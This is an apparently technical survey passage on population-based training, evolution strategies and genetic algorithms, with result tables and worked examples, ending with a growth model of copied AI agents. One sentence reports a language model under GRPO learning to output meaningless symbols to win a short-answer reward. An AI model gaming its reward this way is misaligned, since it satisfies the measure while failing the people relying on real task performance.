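Doulazmi and colleagues tested how much greedy selection hurts performance on five locomotion tasks in Brax, a fast physics simulator. Each population had 32 agents, each starting with a random learning rate and entropy cost drawn from hundredfold ranges. Every million steps, the bottom quarter copied the top quarter and multiplied the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.25. Random search also used 32 agents but kept their initial settings throughout. The table shows the best agent's score, averaged over the middle half of seven seeds. The single agent used the default settings.

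| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Single agent, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 14,934 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 1,822 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,102 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 4,262 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 4,261 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

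After 50 million steps, population-based training (PBT) was ahead of random search on Walker2D, behind it on Humanoid and close to it on the other tasks. By a billion steps, PBT was about level on Hopper and trailed on every other task, by 7% to 13% on Humanoid, Ant and HalfCheetah and by 45% on Walker2D. On Walker2D, PBT gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score. A single agent with default settings also beat the best of the 32 agents that PBT trained.

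Noisy scores can't explain much of these losses, because each score was an average over 512 episodes. Random search had an advantage because there were only two settings to tune, so 32 random draws probably included a good combination. But the two methods started from the same ranges and used the same amount of training, so the losses came from the selection steps.

### Cloning with fixed settings

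To separate the two kinds of collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all 32 agents at the default settings, so that selection could only copy weights, and compared them with 32 independent agents on the same settings. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying helped because it spread the progress of agents that had been lucky in training. But scores on both tasks fell once the method also tuned the settings, so the large loss on Walker2D probably came mainly from hyperparameter collapse. Elsewhere, copying weights could by itself leave the population behind independent agents.

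By contrast, copying alone raised the average accuracy on logic puzzles in the language-model experiments of Xu and colleagues. They also trained eight separate models using, from the start, the settings that their full method had reached by the end of a run on another benchmark, Nemotron. These models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the full method, so copying partly trained weights contributed to the gain.

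Two features of their setup probably protect it. All eight models start from the same pretrained weights, so cloning has no distinct founders to eliminate. The method also replaces a member with a copy only when that member is far behind, whereas Doulazmi and colleagues replaced a quarter of the population in every round.

### More members and old checkpoints

A larger population takes longer to lose its diversity, but the evidence that it improves results is mixed. When Doulazmi and colleagues raised the number of agents from 32 to 80, population-based training improved greatly on Hopper but remained inadequate on Walker2D. On Humanoid, going from 32 to 64 agents made it worse. They suggest that a larger population finds a high-scoring local optimum sooner, and selection then fills the population with copies of the agent that found it.

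Another version stored the 16 best agents found so far and put them back into the population every 50 rounds. This helped on Hopper, where performance often dropped suddenly in ordinary runs. On Humanoid, the stored agents soon all came from the same local optimum, because choosing them by score alone still favored short-term gains.

### How often to select

Selecting less often gives a slow starter more time before the next comparison. Chebykin (2026), in *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*, expresses the choice as

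total training steps = number of rounds × steps per round

When the total amount of training is fixed, using more rounds of selection means basing each decision on a shorter stretch of training. But using fewer rounds gives the population less chance to explore settings and produces coarser schedules. Chebykin found that the papers on population-based methods used about 200, 20, 50 and 150 rounds without discussing the choice.

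Doulazmi and colleagues ran population-based training with selection rounds every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. The 50-million-step interval worked best on Humanoid, and the 25-million-step interval worked best on HalfCheetah. Most of the slower versions also beat random search, so selection still helped when it was infrequent. But with longer intervals, poor agents survive longer and the population learns less from the same amount of training.

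Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, also found that the best interval depends on the task. They tested five population-based methods with eight members and intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of the training budget. The two longer intervals worked best on Humanoid, and the two shorter ones worked best on Hopper. Finding the best interval for a new task requires trying several, which multiplies the compute needed.

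IPBT changes the interval between selections during a run. The interval starts at 1% of the budget, which brings quick early gains. When scores stop improving meaningfully, the program doubles the interval and restarts the population. Half of the members begin again from random weights. The others keep their trained weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with random noise. This preserves some of what they learned and may help them escape a poor solution.

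On eight tasks, half in image classification and half in reinforcement learning, IPBT beat all five competing methods when their intervals were not tuned. When those methods used the best of four intervals for each task, one of them, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher than IPBT, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other four still did worse. The tuned methods needed four full runs per task, while IPBT needed one. Of the IPBT variations the researchers tested, the one with a constant interval did worst, which supports their claim that the interval is a large part of the problem.

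### Four groups with different intervals

Doulazmi and colleagues proposed Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training (MF-PBT), which divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight that select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. The fast groups exploit quick gains, while the slow groups allow more time for the effects of an agent's settings to appear. All agents have trained for the same number of steps, so if an agent in a slow group scores higher than those in a fast group, selection in the fast group has probably been too greedy.

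When a group reaches its selection round, the program ranks its eight agents and treats them in pairs.

| Rank in the group | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | They continue unchanged |
| 3–4 | They continue unchanged |
| 5–6 | Better agents from other groups may replace them |
| 7–8 | They copy one of the top two and change its settings slightly |

The groups exchange agents at ranks 5 and 6, and what the program copies depends on which group the better agent comes from. If it comes from a slower group, the program copies both its weights and its settings, which restarts the fast group around a better solution. If it comes from a faster group, the program copies only its weights and combines them with the settings of the slow group's own best agent. The fast group's weights may be useful, but its learning rate may already have collapsed, and copying that rate would spread the collapse to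 the slow group, which is supposed to prevent it.

MF-PBT beat the other methods on all five tasks at both stages of training.

| Task | MF-PBT, 50 million steps | MF-PBT, 1 billion steps | Lead over random search at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,266 | 23,793 | 34% |
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,819 | 13% |
| Ant | 7,115 | 9,654 | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,154 | 5,837 | 6% |
| Walker2D | 3,852 | 9,545 | 36% |

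On Walker2D, MF-PBT's final score was nearly two and a half times that of ordinary population-based training. MF-PBT also brought large improvements when all agents kept the default settings, so its advantage didn't depend on tuning.

A reconstruction of the best agent's history on Humanoid over three billion steps shows that the groups contributed at different stages. The learning rate rose briefly and then fell early on, under rapid selection. Agents from the slow groups then lowered it gradually over a long middle period, and agents from the fast groups cut it sharply at the end to refine the result. This schedule is close to the best plan in the invented example.

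The researchers compared MF-PBT with one version that always copied settings along with weights and another that allowed no exchange between groups. Both versions did worse than MF-PBT, during training and at the end, so the groups need to share weights, but the slow groups need to be kept from copying the fast groups' settings.

The choice of intervals still matters. A version with rounds every 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps was slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D but much worse on Humanoid. The method also needs many agents. Its scores on Humanoid improved considerably when the population grew from 16 to 32 agents, and Chebykin and colleagues doubt that it can work in populations too small to split into groups of reasonable size.

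### Ranking by the rate of improvement

An earlier remedy, FIRE PBT, changes what selection measures. Dalibard and Jaderberg assume that if two networks have similar scores and train with similar settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better. The invented example fits this assumption. A learner at the low rate scores about 56 after 50 million steps, and a learner at the high rate reaches the same score after 13 million. Ordinary selection would rank the two as equal. If both now train at the low rate, however, the first gains about 0.3 points over the next million steps, while the second gains 18 as its jitter shrinks.

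FIRE PBT arranges its groups in a chain. The last group is greedy and selects on the score itself. Every other group selects on how fast its members' weights improve when trained with the best settings from the next group. Separate workers called evaluators measure this by copying a member's weights and those settings, training the combination, and recording the learning curve.

To compare two evaluators, the program finds where the lower curve first reaches the other's starting score, then checks which curve rises higher over the same number of steps from that score. If an evaluator is improving significantly faster than the member whose settings it copied, that member copies the evaluator's weights. Weights trained at a high learning rate can therefore pass along the chain to groups with lower rates.

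On ImageNet, FIRE PBT repaired nearly all of the damage.

| Method | Workers | Test accuracy after retraining on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Hand-made schedule, 50 overall scales tried | 50 | 76.6% |

Each experiment with 50 workers took about 200 days of computing on one core of a Google TPU v3 chip. On the reinforcement learning tasks Ant and Humanoid, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final performance than both population-based training and random search, with three runs per method.

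Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it has no public code and its paper omits details such as how to smooth the learning curves. Its reinforcement-learning experiments also used an algorithm without a public implementation, and its ImageNet experiment was too expensive to repeat. Doulazmi and colleagues also consider the method's assumption strong, and argue that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly.

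Chebykin and colleagues included a version of FIRE PBT in their tests with eight members, and it came last of the five methods. They attribute this to the groups being too small. Dalibard and Jaderberg had used groups of 8 for image classification and 18 for reinforcement learning, plus evaluators, so eight members in total is far below what they recommended.

### Better search for settings

Population-Based Bandits (PB2), the method of Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, keeps the usual copying but replaces the random changes to settings with predictions. After each interval, the program records every member's settings and how much its score rose. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the gain for any settings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Each copy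 gets the settings x that maximise

predicted gain(x) + √β × uncertainty(x)

where β sets how strongly the search favours settings it knows little about. Older records count for less because the best settings change during training. After choosing settings for one copy, the program reduces the uncertainty around them, so the next copy tries something different.

This helps small populations, which can't try many settings at random. The table shows the median best reward over ten seeds for populations of four, trained for a million steps with a round every 50,000 steps.

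| Task | Random search | Population-based training | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 234 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 161 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 1,638 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 8,094 | 8,893 | 8,179 |

Population-based training did worse than random search on three of the four tasks, and PB2 beat both on the same three. With eight members, PB2 outperformed population-based training by 5% on BipedalWalker and 11% on LunarLander. The difference was larger when the allowed settings included very inefficient ones. On BipedalWalker with batch sizes from 5,000 to 200,000, PB2 scored 203 and population-based training scored −12.

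These runs had only 20 selection rounds. Doulazmi and colleagues found that in billion-step runs on Brax, PB2 matched or beat population-based training on most tasks but consistently fell behind random search. They note that they used 32 agents, more than PB2 was designed for. The result still suggests that clumsy exploration of settings is not the cause of greediness.

The reason lies in what PB2 predicts. Its model learns the gain over one interval, F_t − F_{t−1}, where F_t is the score after round t. Parker-Holder and colleagues justify this by adding up the gains over a whole run of T rounds:

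F_T − F_1 = (F_2 − F_1) + (F_3 − F_2) + … + (F_T − F_{T−1})

The intermediate scores cancel, so maximising the sum of the gains maximises the final score. This is correct if the program chooses the whole schedule at once. But PB2 chooses one interval at a time, and the largest gain now may reduce every later gain. In the invented example, the low rate gains 18 points in the first million steps and the high rate only 4, but after 50 million steps the low rate has gained 36 points in total and the patient schedule 76.

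Parker-Holder and colleagues also prove that if the best settings change slowly enough, PB2's total shortfall against the best choice at each interval grows more slowly than the length of the run. Chebykin accepts the bound but points out that making the best choice at each interval is the greedy schedule, so the guarantee is that PB2 will approach the greedy result. This guarantee suits a problem like setting a thermostat, where today's setting hardly affects what is possible tomorrow, but cutting a learning rate too early limits all later training. Randomly changing settings optimizes the same short-term target less efficiently, so it can reach a better final score by accident.

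Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, found the same pattern when they compared five population-based methods on image classification and reinforcement learning. Methods that choose settings with a statistical model tended to be greedier than methods that change them at random. The model-based methods did better on tasks where quick gains also help in the long run, and worse on tasks where quick gains don't. No method was best on both kinds of task.

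## Selecting and mutating weights without gradient descent

Every method described so far that copies weights by selection also trains by gradient descent between rounds, and much of the damage in long runs came from how greedy selection set the learning rate. A program can also improve networks without gradients by adding random noise to their weights and selecting among the results. The two main algorithms that do this treat the population in opposite ways.

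A *genetic algorithm* keeps an archive of N networks. In the form that Nisioti and colleagues describe, each generation has three steps:

1. Draw parents at random from the archive, all with the same chance, and add Gaussian noise of scale σ to their weights to make offspring.
2. Score the offspring on the task.
3. Pool the archive with the offspring and keep the N fittest.

An *evolution strategy* keeps a single network θ. At each step it makes n noisy copies θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ holds one random number per weight. It scores each copy to get Fᵢ, and then moves the one network:

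θ ← θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here α is a learning rate. The update moves θ further towards copies that score well than towards copies that score badly. The program then discards all the copies.

### One step with four copies

The toy problem from the earlier sections, where the score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), is small enough to work through by hand. The network starts at θ = [0.9, 0.9], where it scores −0.42, and the noise scale σ is 0.1.

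| Copy | Noise ε | Weights of the copy | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.04, 0.92) | −0.728 | (−1.02, −0.15) |
| 2 | (−1.4, −0.2) | (0.76, 0.88) | −0.152 | (0.21, 0.03) |
| 3 | (0.2, −1.4) | (0.92, 0.76) | −0.224 | (−0.04, 0.31) |
| 4 | (−0.2, 1.4) | (0.88, 1.04) | −0.656 | (0.13, −0.92) |

The last column adds up to (−0.72, −0.72). Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives an estimated slope of −1.8 for each weight, and with α = 0.1 both weights move from 0.9 to 0.72. The network now scores 0.16, better than any of the four copies. The estimate equals the true slope at the starting point only because these four noise vectors balance one another. Estimates from random draws would scatter around the true value.

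A genetic algorithm with an archive of two, both initially this same network, would instead keep copies 2 and 3 unchanged and drop their parent. The next generation would then build on two distinct networks, one further along on θ₀ and the other on θ₁.

Averaging works well here because there is one peak and every good copy lies in its direction. Suppose instead that a single weight decides how a peon gets past an enemy. At +1 it goes round to the left, at −1 it goes round to the right, and at 0 it walks straight into the enemy. A genetic algorithm can keep both +1 and −1 in its population. An evolution strategy centred at 0, with one copy at +1 and another at −1 that both score F, adds F × (+1) to F × (−1) and gets zero, so the weight stays at 0.

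In terms of ancestry, an evolution strategy has the narrowest population possible. However many copies it tests, their common ancestor is one step back.

### What the 2017 experiments showed

Such and colleagues used a stricter genetic algorithm than the archive version. Each generation, it kept one unaltered copy of the best member and filled the rest of the population with mutated offspring of the top T members.

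| Task | Population | Parents (T) | Noise scale σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1,001 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Humanoid walking | 12,501 | 625 | 0.00224 |
| Maze seen as an image | 20,001 | 61 | 0.005 |

In the Atari experiments, the ten highest scorers each played 30 more episodes before the best was chosen, to reduce the effect of luck.

A population of 1,001 can still lose its diversity, because only 20 members have offspring. Two random members therefore have about a 1/20 chance of sharing a parent. By the same reasoning as for truncation in population-based training, random variation alone would leave the whole population descended from a single founder after roughly forty generations. The longest Atari runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations.

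The program stored each network as the random seed of its founder and the seed of every later mutation, and rebuilt the four million weights from these seeds. This list of seeds is also a complete record of the network's lineage, and it is 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the weights.

On thirteen Atari games, the genetic algorithm, the evolution strategy and the Q-learning method DQN each got the best score on three, and A3C, which trains the policy by gradient descent, got the best score on four. The budgets were unequal, as DQN learned from 200 million frames over seven to ten days, while the genetic algorithm used a billion frames but finished in one to four hours, depending on the machine.

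Such and colleagues also tried random search, which scored freshly initialised networks and kept the best. It beat DQN on three of the thirteen games and A3C on six. On Frostbite, random search took under an hour to find a network that scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797. Selection did help, since the genetic algorithm beat random search on all thirteen games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. But part of evolution's apparent success came from how common decent networks are near a random starting point.

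The evolution strategy in those comparisons came from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, which used about 10,000 copies per step. Its main result was that training speeds up when spread across many machines. If all the machines have one another's random seeds, each can rebuild every noise vector, so they need to exchange only one score per copy. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. After about an hour on 720 cores, the method did better than A3C on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on 28.

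The OpenAI team explained that an evolution strategy should have the advantage when episodes are long. Gradient methods for policies usually explore by adding randomness to every action, so the variance of their gradient estimate grows with the length of the episode. An evolution strategy instead adds randomness to the weights once, before the episode starts, and keeps it fixed, so the variance from exploration doesn't grow with episode length. However, the strategy needed three to ten times as many frames as A3C to match it on most games.

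The team replaced raw scores with ranks before each update, so that a single outlier could not distort it. On some Atari games, noisy copies of the network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so selection had nothing to choose between. Normalising each layer's inputs against a fixed batch of observations made the copies respond to the screen and fixed most of this problem.

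### Why evolution strategies find tolerant weights

It is tempting to read the update formula as a slow way of computing a gradient. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that this is wrong unless σ is tiny. An evolution strategy climbs the average score of its copies,

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

which can differ a good deal from F(θ), the score of the network in the middle. An invented landscape with one weight shows the effect. One region scores 10, but only within 0.01 of its centre. Another scores 6 anywhere within 0.1 of its centre. Everything else scores zero.

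| Region | Score at the centre | Average over copies, σ = 0.02 | Average over copies, σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak | 10 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Broad plateau | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With the smaller mutation noise, networks on the narrow peak take over the population, but with the larger noise, most of their copies fall off the peak, so networks on the plateau take over instead.

Lehman and colleagues used several two-weight landscapes to show that large noise can help or hurt an evolution strategy. On one, small bumps block the way to the main peak. The strategy with large noise passed over them, while gradient following stopped at the first bump. On another, the path to the top narrows as it rises. The strategy with large noise stopped partway, while gradient following reached the top. On a ring-shaped landscape with a hole of zero reward in the middle, the strategy with large noise settled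 in the hole because most of its noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. The copies' average reward was high, although the network itself scored zero.

They then tested whether the same thing happens in a network of 167,000 weights. They trained ten humanoid walkers with each of three methods: an evolution strategy, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, and TRPO, which follows gradients and limits how far each update can change the policy. All the walkers scored about 6,000. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each walker with σ = 0.02, ran each copy for 100 episodes, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. The walkers trained with the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others.

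The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust to weight noise than those trained by TRPO, which never adds noise to weights. This was true even when the test used the genetic algorithm's own smaller noise of 0.00224. Although all members of its population come from mutation, selection scores a mutant on its own performance, not on how its mutants would perform, so a network on a narrow fitness peak survives as long as it performs well. Training failed when the genetic algorithm's noise was raised to the evolution strategy's level, because too few offspring were as good as their parents.

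The genetic algorithm also took about 62.5 million episodes to reach the same score, compared with one million. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether tolerance to random weight changes also makes agents more tolerant of other changes, such as a noisier environment or a new opponent.

### Putting a gradient learner into the population

Gradient methods learn from every action and every reward along the way, while an evolved member gets one number per episode. Several hybrids try to have both. The best known is Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (ERL), from *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It runs an evolving population next to one learner that trains by gradient descent, and something different travels each way:

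- Experience goes from the population to the learner. Every episode that a member plays to earn its fitness score also becomes training data.
- Weights go from the learner to the population. From time to time the program puts a copy of the learner in a member's place, and the copy then competes, mutates and reproduces like the rest.

The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that ERL outperformed the gradient methods PPO and DDPG, and also the genetic algorithm alone, on simulated robots. If the learner fails, it does little harm to the population because selection soon removes its copies. Weak members of the population can harm the learner, however, because it trains on their episodes. Vincent and colleagues found this problem with shared replay buffers.

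A successful learner causes a different problem by making the population less varied. If its copy always ranks first, its descendants fill a population of ten in about five rounds under truncation at 20%. The members then behave much like the learner, which no longer gets the varied experience the population was meant to supply.

This can happen even when the learner is no better than anyone else. Suppose scores are pure noise and each inserted copy of the learner overwrites a random member of a population of ten. The founders' expected share of the population then shrinks by a tenth with each insertion. After seven insertions, the learner's descendants make up about half the population, and after 22 about 90%. Inserting copies less often slows this down, but the population then benefits less from the gradients.

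CEM-RL, which Pourchot and Sigaud introduced in 2018, combines gradients with a method closer to an evolution strategy. The program stores a mean network and a variance for each weight, and samples a new population from them at every step. Half of the sampled networks take gradient steps, using a shared value network, before they are scored, and the rest are scored unchanged. The program then computes the new mean and variances from the best half of the whole population. The trained networks dominate this average when the gradient steps help, and the untrained ones dominate when the steps do damage. No individual survives the step, so there are no lineages for the learner to displace.

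In ERL-Re², a later version of ERL, all the agents share the layers that process the input, and each has its own final linear layer that picks the actions. Crossing two agents can therefore combine whole behaviours. The survey reports that ERL-Re² beat DDPG and the original ERL on four simulated robot tasks.

In Zhang and Yin (2020), *Lineage Evolution Reinforcement Learning*, all the members are gradient learners of the DQN family, and the genetic algorithm selects, mutates and crosses them. The unusual part is the fitness:

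fitness = w₁ × current performance + w₂ × lineage value

The lineage value comes from past performance and passes from parent to offspring. It is meant to keep a good learner from being removed when it has just had an unlucky evaluation or met unfamiliar situations. Adding it to the original algorithms improved their results on some Atari games. But inheriting the value makes relatives rank similarly, which should speed up the loss of lineages.

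### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried evolution strategies on language models with several billion weights, using 30 copies of the model and changing every weight. Until then, most researchers had thought the method was hopeless for language models because it had needed 10,000 copies to train a few million weights.

The algorithm is nearly the plain one. It subtracts the mean from the 30 scores and divides by the standard deviation, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the task. Each copy always picks its most probable next word, so any difference between two scores comes from the weights and not from luck in sampling. To save memory, the program adds noise to a single model one layer at a time, scores the model, and then subtracts the same noise.

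The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The baselines were five variants of reinforcement learning, including PPO and GRPO, a standard method that compares several answers to the same question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Best of five gradient variants | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
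| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, while the researchers tuned the gradient methods separately for each one. The two approaches did about equally well in mathematics. On the MATH500 benchmark, three models trained with each approach scored between 77% and 81%, up from 53% before training. The evolution strategy also raised accuracy from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku and from 0.2% to 29.5% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, but these two tasks had no gradient baseline.

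It is still unclear why 30 copies are enough, since each update can only move the model along a mixture of 30 random directions out of billions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a language model may depend on few directions. The OpenAI team made a related point in 2017. Feeding a simple model every input twice doubles its number of weights but makes the problem no harder, and the strategy behaves as before once the noise and the learning rate are halved.

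Another experiment rewarded a model only for giving short answers. With little or no penalty for drifting away from the original model, GRPO sometimes learned to print a few meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and never did this. Qiu and colleagues give the same explanation as for Lehman's landscapes, that a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights scores poorly when averaged over noisy copies. They say that direct evidence for this is still missing. The evolution strategy's reward also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation over four seeds of 0.004 with one setting and 0.008 with another, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

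*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) extends the comparison to solution coverage, the share of mathematics problems that a model gets right in at least one of k attempts. According to its subtitle, evolution strategies improve coverage.

### Do evolved language models forget more?

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy code with a different implementation of GRPO, using two small models, four tasks and 200 training examples per task. GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO led by 56.4% to 53.0%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had found the evolution strategy ahead. Abdi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in implementation, settings or measurement. With Llama 3.2-1B on the same task, GRPO led by 37.6%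 to 15.2%, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that the two methods are close. These figures are peak validation accuracies, which overstate the performance of both methods.

They were mainly concerned with what else changes, so they kept testing Qwen2.5-1.5B on HellaSwag while training it on Countdown. HellaSwag is a common-sense benchmark in which the model picks the most likely ending to a short description. The score stayed flat under GRPO but fell under the evolution strategy, ending about 10% below its best. With the evolution strategy, it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had nearly stopped improving, at about 200 steps.

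The differences in how the weights changed may explain this. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the model about a thousand times as far from its starting point as GRPO had. About 95% of the weights had changed by less than a millionth with GRPO, while nearly all of them had changed by more than that with the evolution strategy.

The update formula predicts roughly this. A weight that has no influence on the Countdown score still has its noise added to the sum. With 30 normalised scores, the sum divided by 30 has a standard deviation of 1/√30, about 0.18, and the learning rate of 0.0005 turns that into a random push of about 0.00009 at every step. Over 500 steps the pushes add up, as a random walk, to about 0.002, which is twice the noise scale of 0.001 that the copies use. In effect these weights undergo genetic drift, and selection on the Countdown score does not oppose the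 drift even if it damages something the model knew before.

So the finding is compatible with Lehman's. An evolution strategy favours weights around which the trained task survives random changes, and there is no reason for other tasks to survive them as well. The finding is harder to reconcile with the short-answer experiment, where the evolution strategy and GRPO reached similar rewards (0.889 and 0.881) but the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their answers from the original model's was 0.27 and 1.38. But that experiment used a model of seven billion weights, and the divergence compares the models' output, not their skill at an unrelated task. Weights can also change a lot without changing the output much.

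Nisioti and colleagues call the evidence on language models inconclusive. In their own tests on small controllers, evolution strategies best balanced learning new tasks with keeping old ones. The evidence against evolution strategies comes from one model, one training task and one measure of old skills. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is narrow, and note that a larger population would make the updates less noisy. By the calculation above, going from 30 copies to 120 would halve the drift but take four times the computation per step. Stopping at step 200, when Countdown accuracy levelled off, would have avoided part of the loss of old skills without extra computation.

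## What uniform populations fail at

An engineer who wants one good controller may not mind that copying has made the population uniform. The usual objection is that uniform populations are brittle, because whatever defeats one member defeats them all. How well the evidence supports this objection depends on what changes after selection.

### One bad state for every copy

The theoretical case rests on a growth model that Brennan and Lo published in 2011. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to AI agents that are copied or discarded through selection.

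In each generation, every copy of an agent chooses between two actions, A and B. A is right in a fraction p of generations and B in the rest, and the answer is the same for all copies. A copy that chose correctly leaves m copies, and the others leave none. If a share f of the lineage chooses A, its size is multiplied by mf when A is right and by m(1 − f) when B is right. Over T generations, A is right about pT times, so

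final size ≈ starting size × (mf)^(pT) × (m(1 − f))^((1−p)T)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the long-run growth rate:

G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of the lineage's growth rate with respect to f, the share choosing A, is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), where p is the probability that A is right. The slope is positive when f is below p, zero at f = p and negative above it, so the lineage grows fastest when f = p. The table uses p = 0.8 and m = 2.

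| Share choosing A | Chance that one copy is right | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct after 5 generations on average |

A single copy does best by always choosing A, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time B is right. Yet after ten generations, the all-A lineage has an expected size of 110 times its start, against 22 times for the lineage that splits 80 to 20. The all-A figure comes entirely from the 11% of cases in which A was right all ten times and the lineage grew 1,024-fold, while in the other 89% the lineage died out.

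Selection can't prepare a lineage for a change that has not happened yet. Brennan and colleagues consider a test environment, or sandbox, that always rewards A. In it, the lineage that splits 80 to 20 between A and B grows 0.8 times as fast as the all-A lineage, and after ten generations it is 11% as large. The sandbox therefore favours the all-A lineage, which will die out the first time B is right.

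The result depends on several conditions, the most important being that all copies face the same state. If each copy faced its own independent state, about 80% of those choosing A would be right in every generation, and the best policy would be for every copy to choose A. Brennan and colleagues calculate that when the state is shared only half the time, it is best for 88% of copies to choose A.

Splitting the lineage helps only if the wrong choice is also close to fatal. If the wrong choice leaves r times as many copies as the right one, the same calculus gives a best share of (p(1 + r) − r)/(1 − r), up to a limit of 1. With p = 0.8, the best share is 87% when r is 0.1, and splitting no longer helps when r is 0.25 or more.

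The model fits population-based training (PBT) poorly, because PBT keeps the population size fixed by refilling empty places. A PBT population in which every member fails does not die out, and gradient descent may let its members recover. The model better describes many copies of one controller working in the world at the same time, or a market that removes bankrupt agents.

The copies also don't need different weights, because in the model only their actions need to vary. One network can supply that variety if it chooses A with probability 0.8 and each copy draws its own random numbers. With only ten copies this protection is imperfect, since all ten choose A 11% of the time.

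### When the task changes

Nisioti and colleagues tested populations on runs of twenty tasks, and no method received a signal when the task changed. Some runs went through a sequence of tasks, and others alternated between two. A change might add a fixed random offset to everything the controller observed, make the pole in a balancing task three times as long, or reverse the actions so that "left" meant right. The controllers ranged from a network of 371 weights driving a car up a hill to one of 1.1 million weights solving physics puzzles from images.

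The researchers compared a genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy, the gradient method PPO, three versions of PPO designed for changing tasks, and PBT-PPO, in which eight PPO learners periodically copied one another's weights. Every method was allowed the same number of simulated steps within each environment. The researchers judged each population by a single controller, made by averaging its members' weights. This puts a varied population at a disadvantage, because the average of two networks that solve a task in different ways may not solve it.

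Let R(i, j) be the return on task i after training on task j, and let T be the last task. The two main measures were

learning accuracy = average of R(i, i)

forgetting = average of R(i, i) − R(i, T) over the earlier tasks

and the overall score was learning accuracy minus forgetting. With two alternating tasks, they measured forgetting at the next switch instead. A controller that reaches 0.9 on each new task but ends with 0.3 on the old ones scores 0.3 overall. One that reaches only 0.7 and keeps 0.65 scores 0.65.

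The genetic algorithm had the highest learning accuracy on new tasks in ten of the eighteen settings, but it forgot more than the evolution strategy in all eighteen. The evolution strategy had the best overall score in eight settings, significantly ahead of every gradient method. No gradient method achieved the equivalent in any setting.

Nisioti and colleagues explain both results by how widely each method spreads its networks. The members of the genetic algorithm's population usually lie far apart in weight space, so when the task changes, one of them may already solve the new task. Its descendants then replace the other members, and the population loses the old skill. The evolution strategy has only one network, but it favours weights that still work after random changes, as the walking experiments of Lehman and colleagues showed. If many nearby networks also solve the current task, some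 may solve the next one too.

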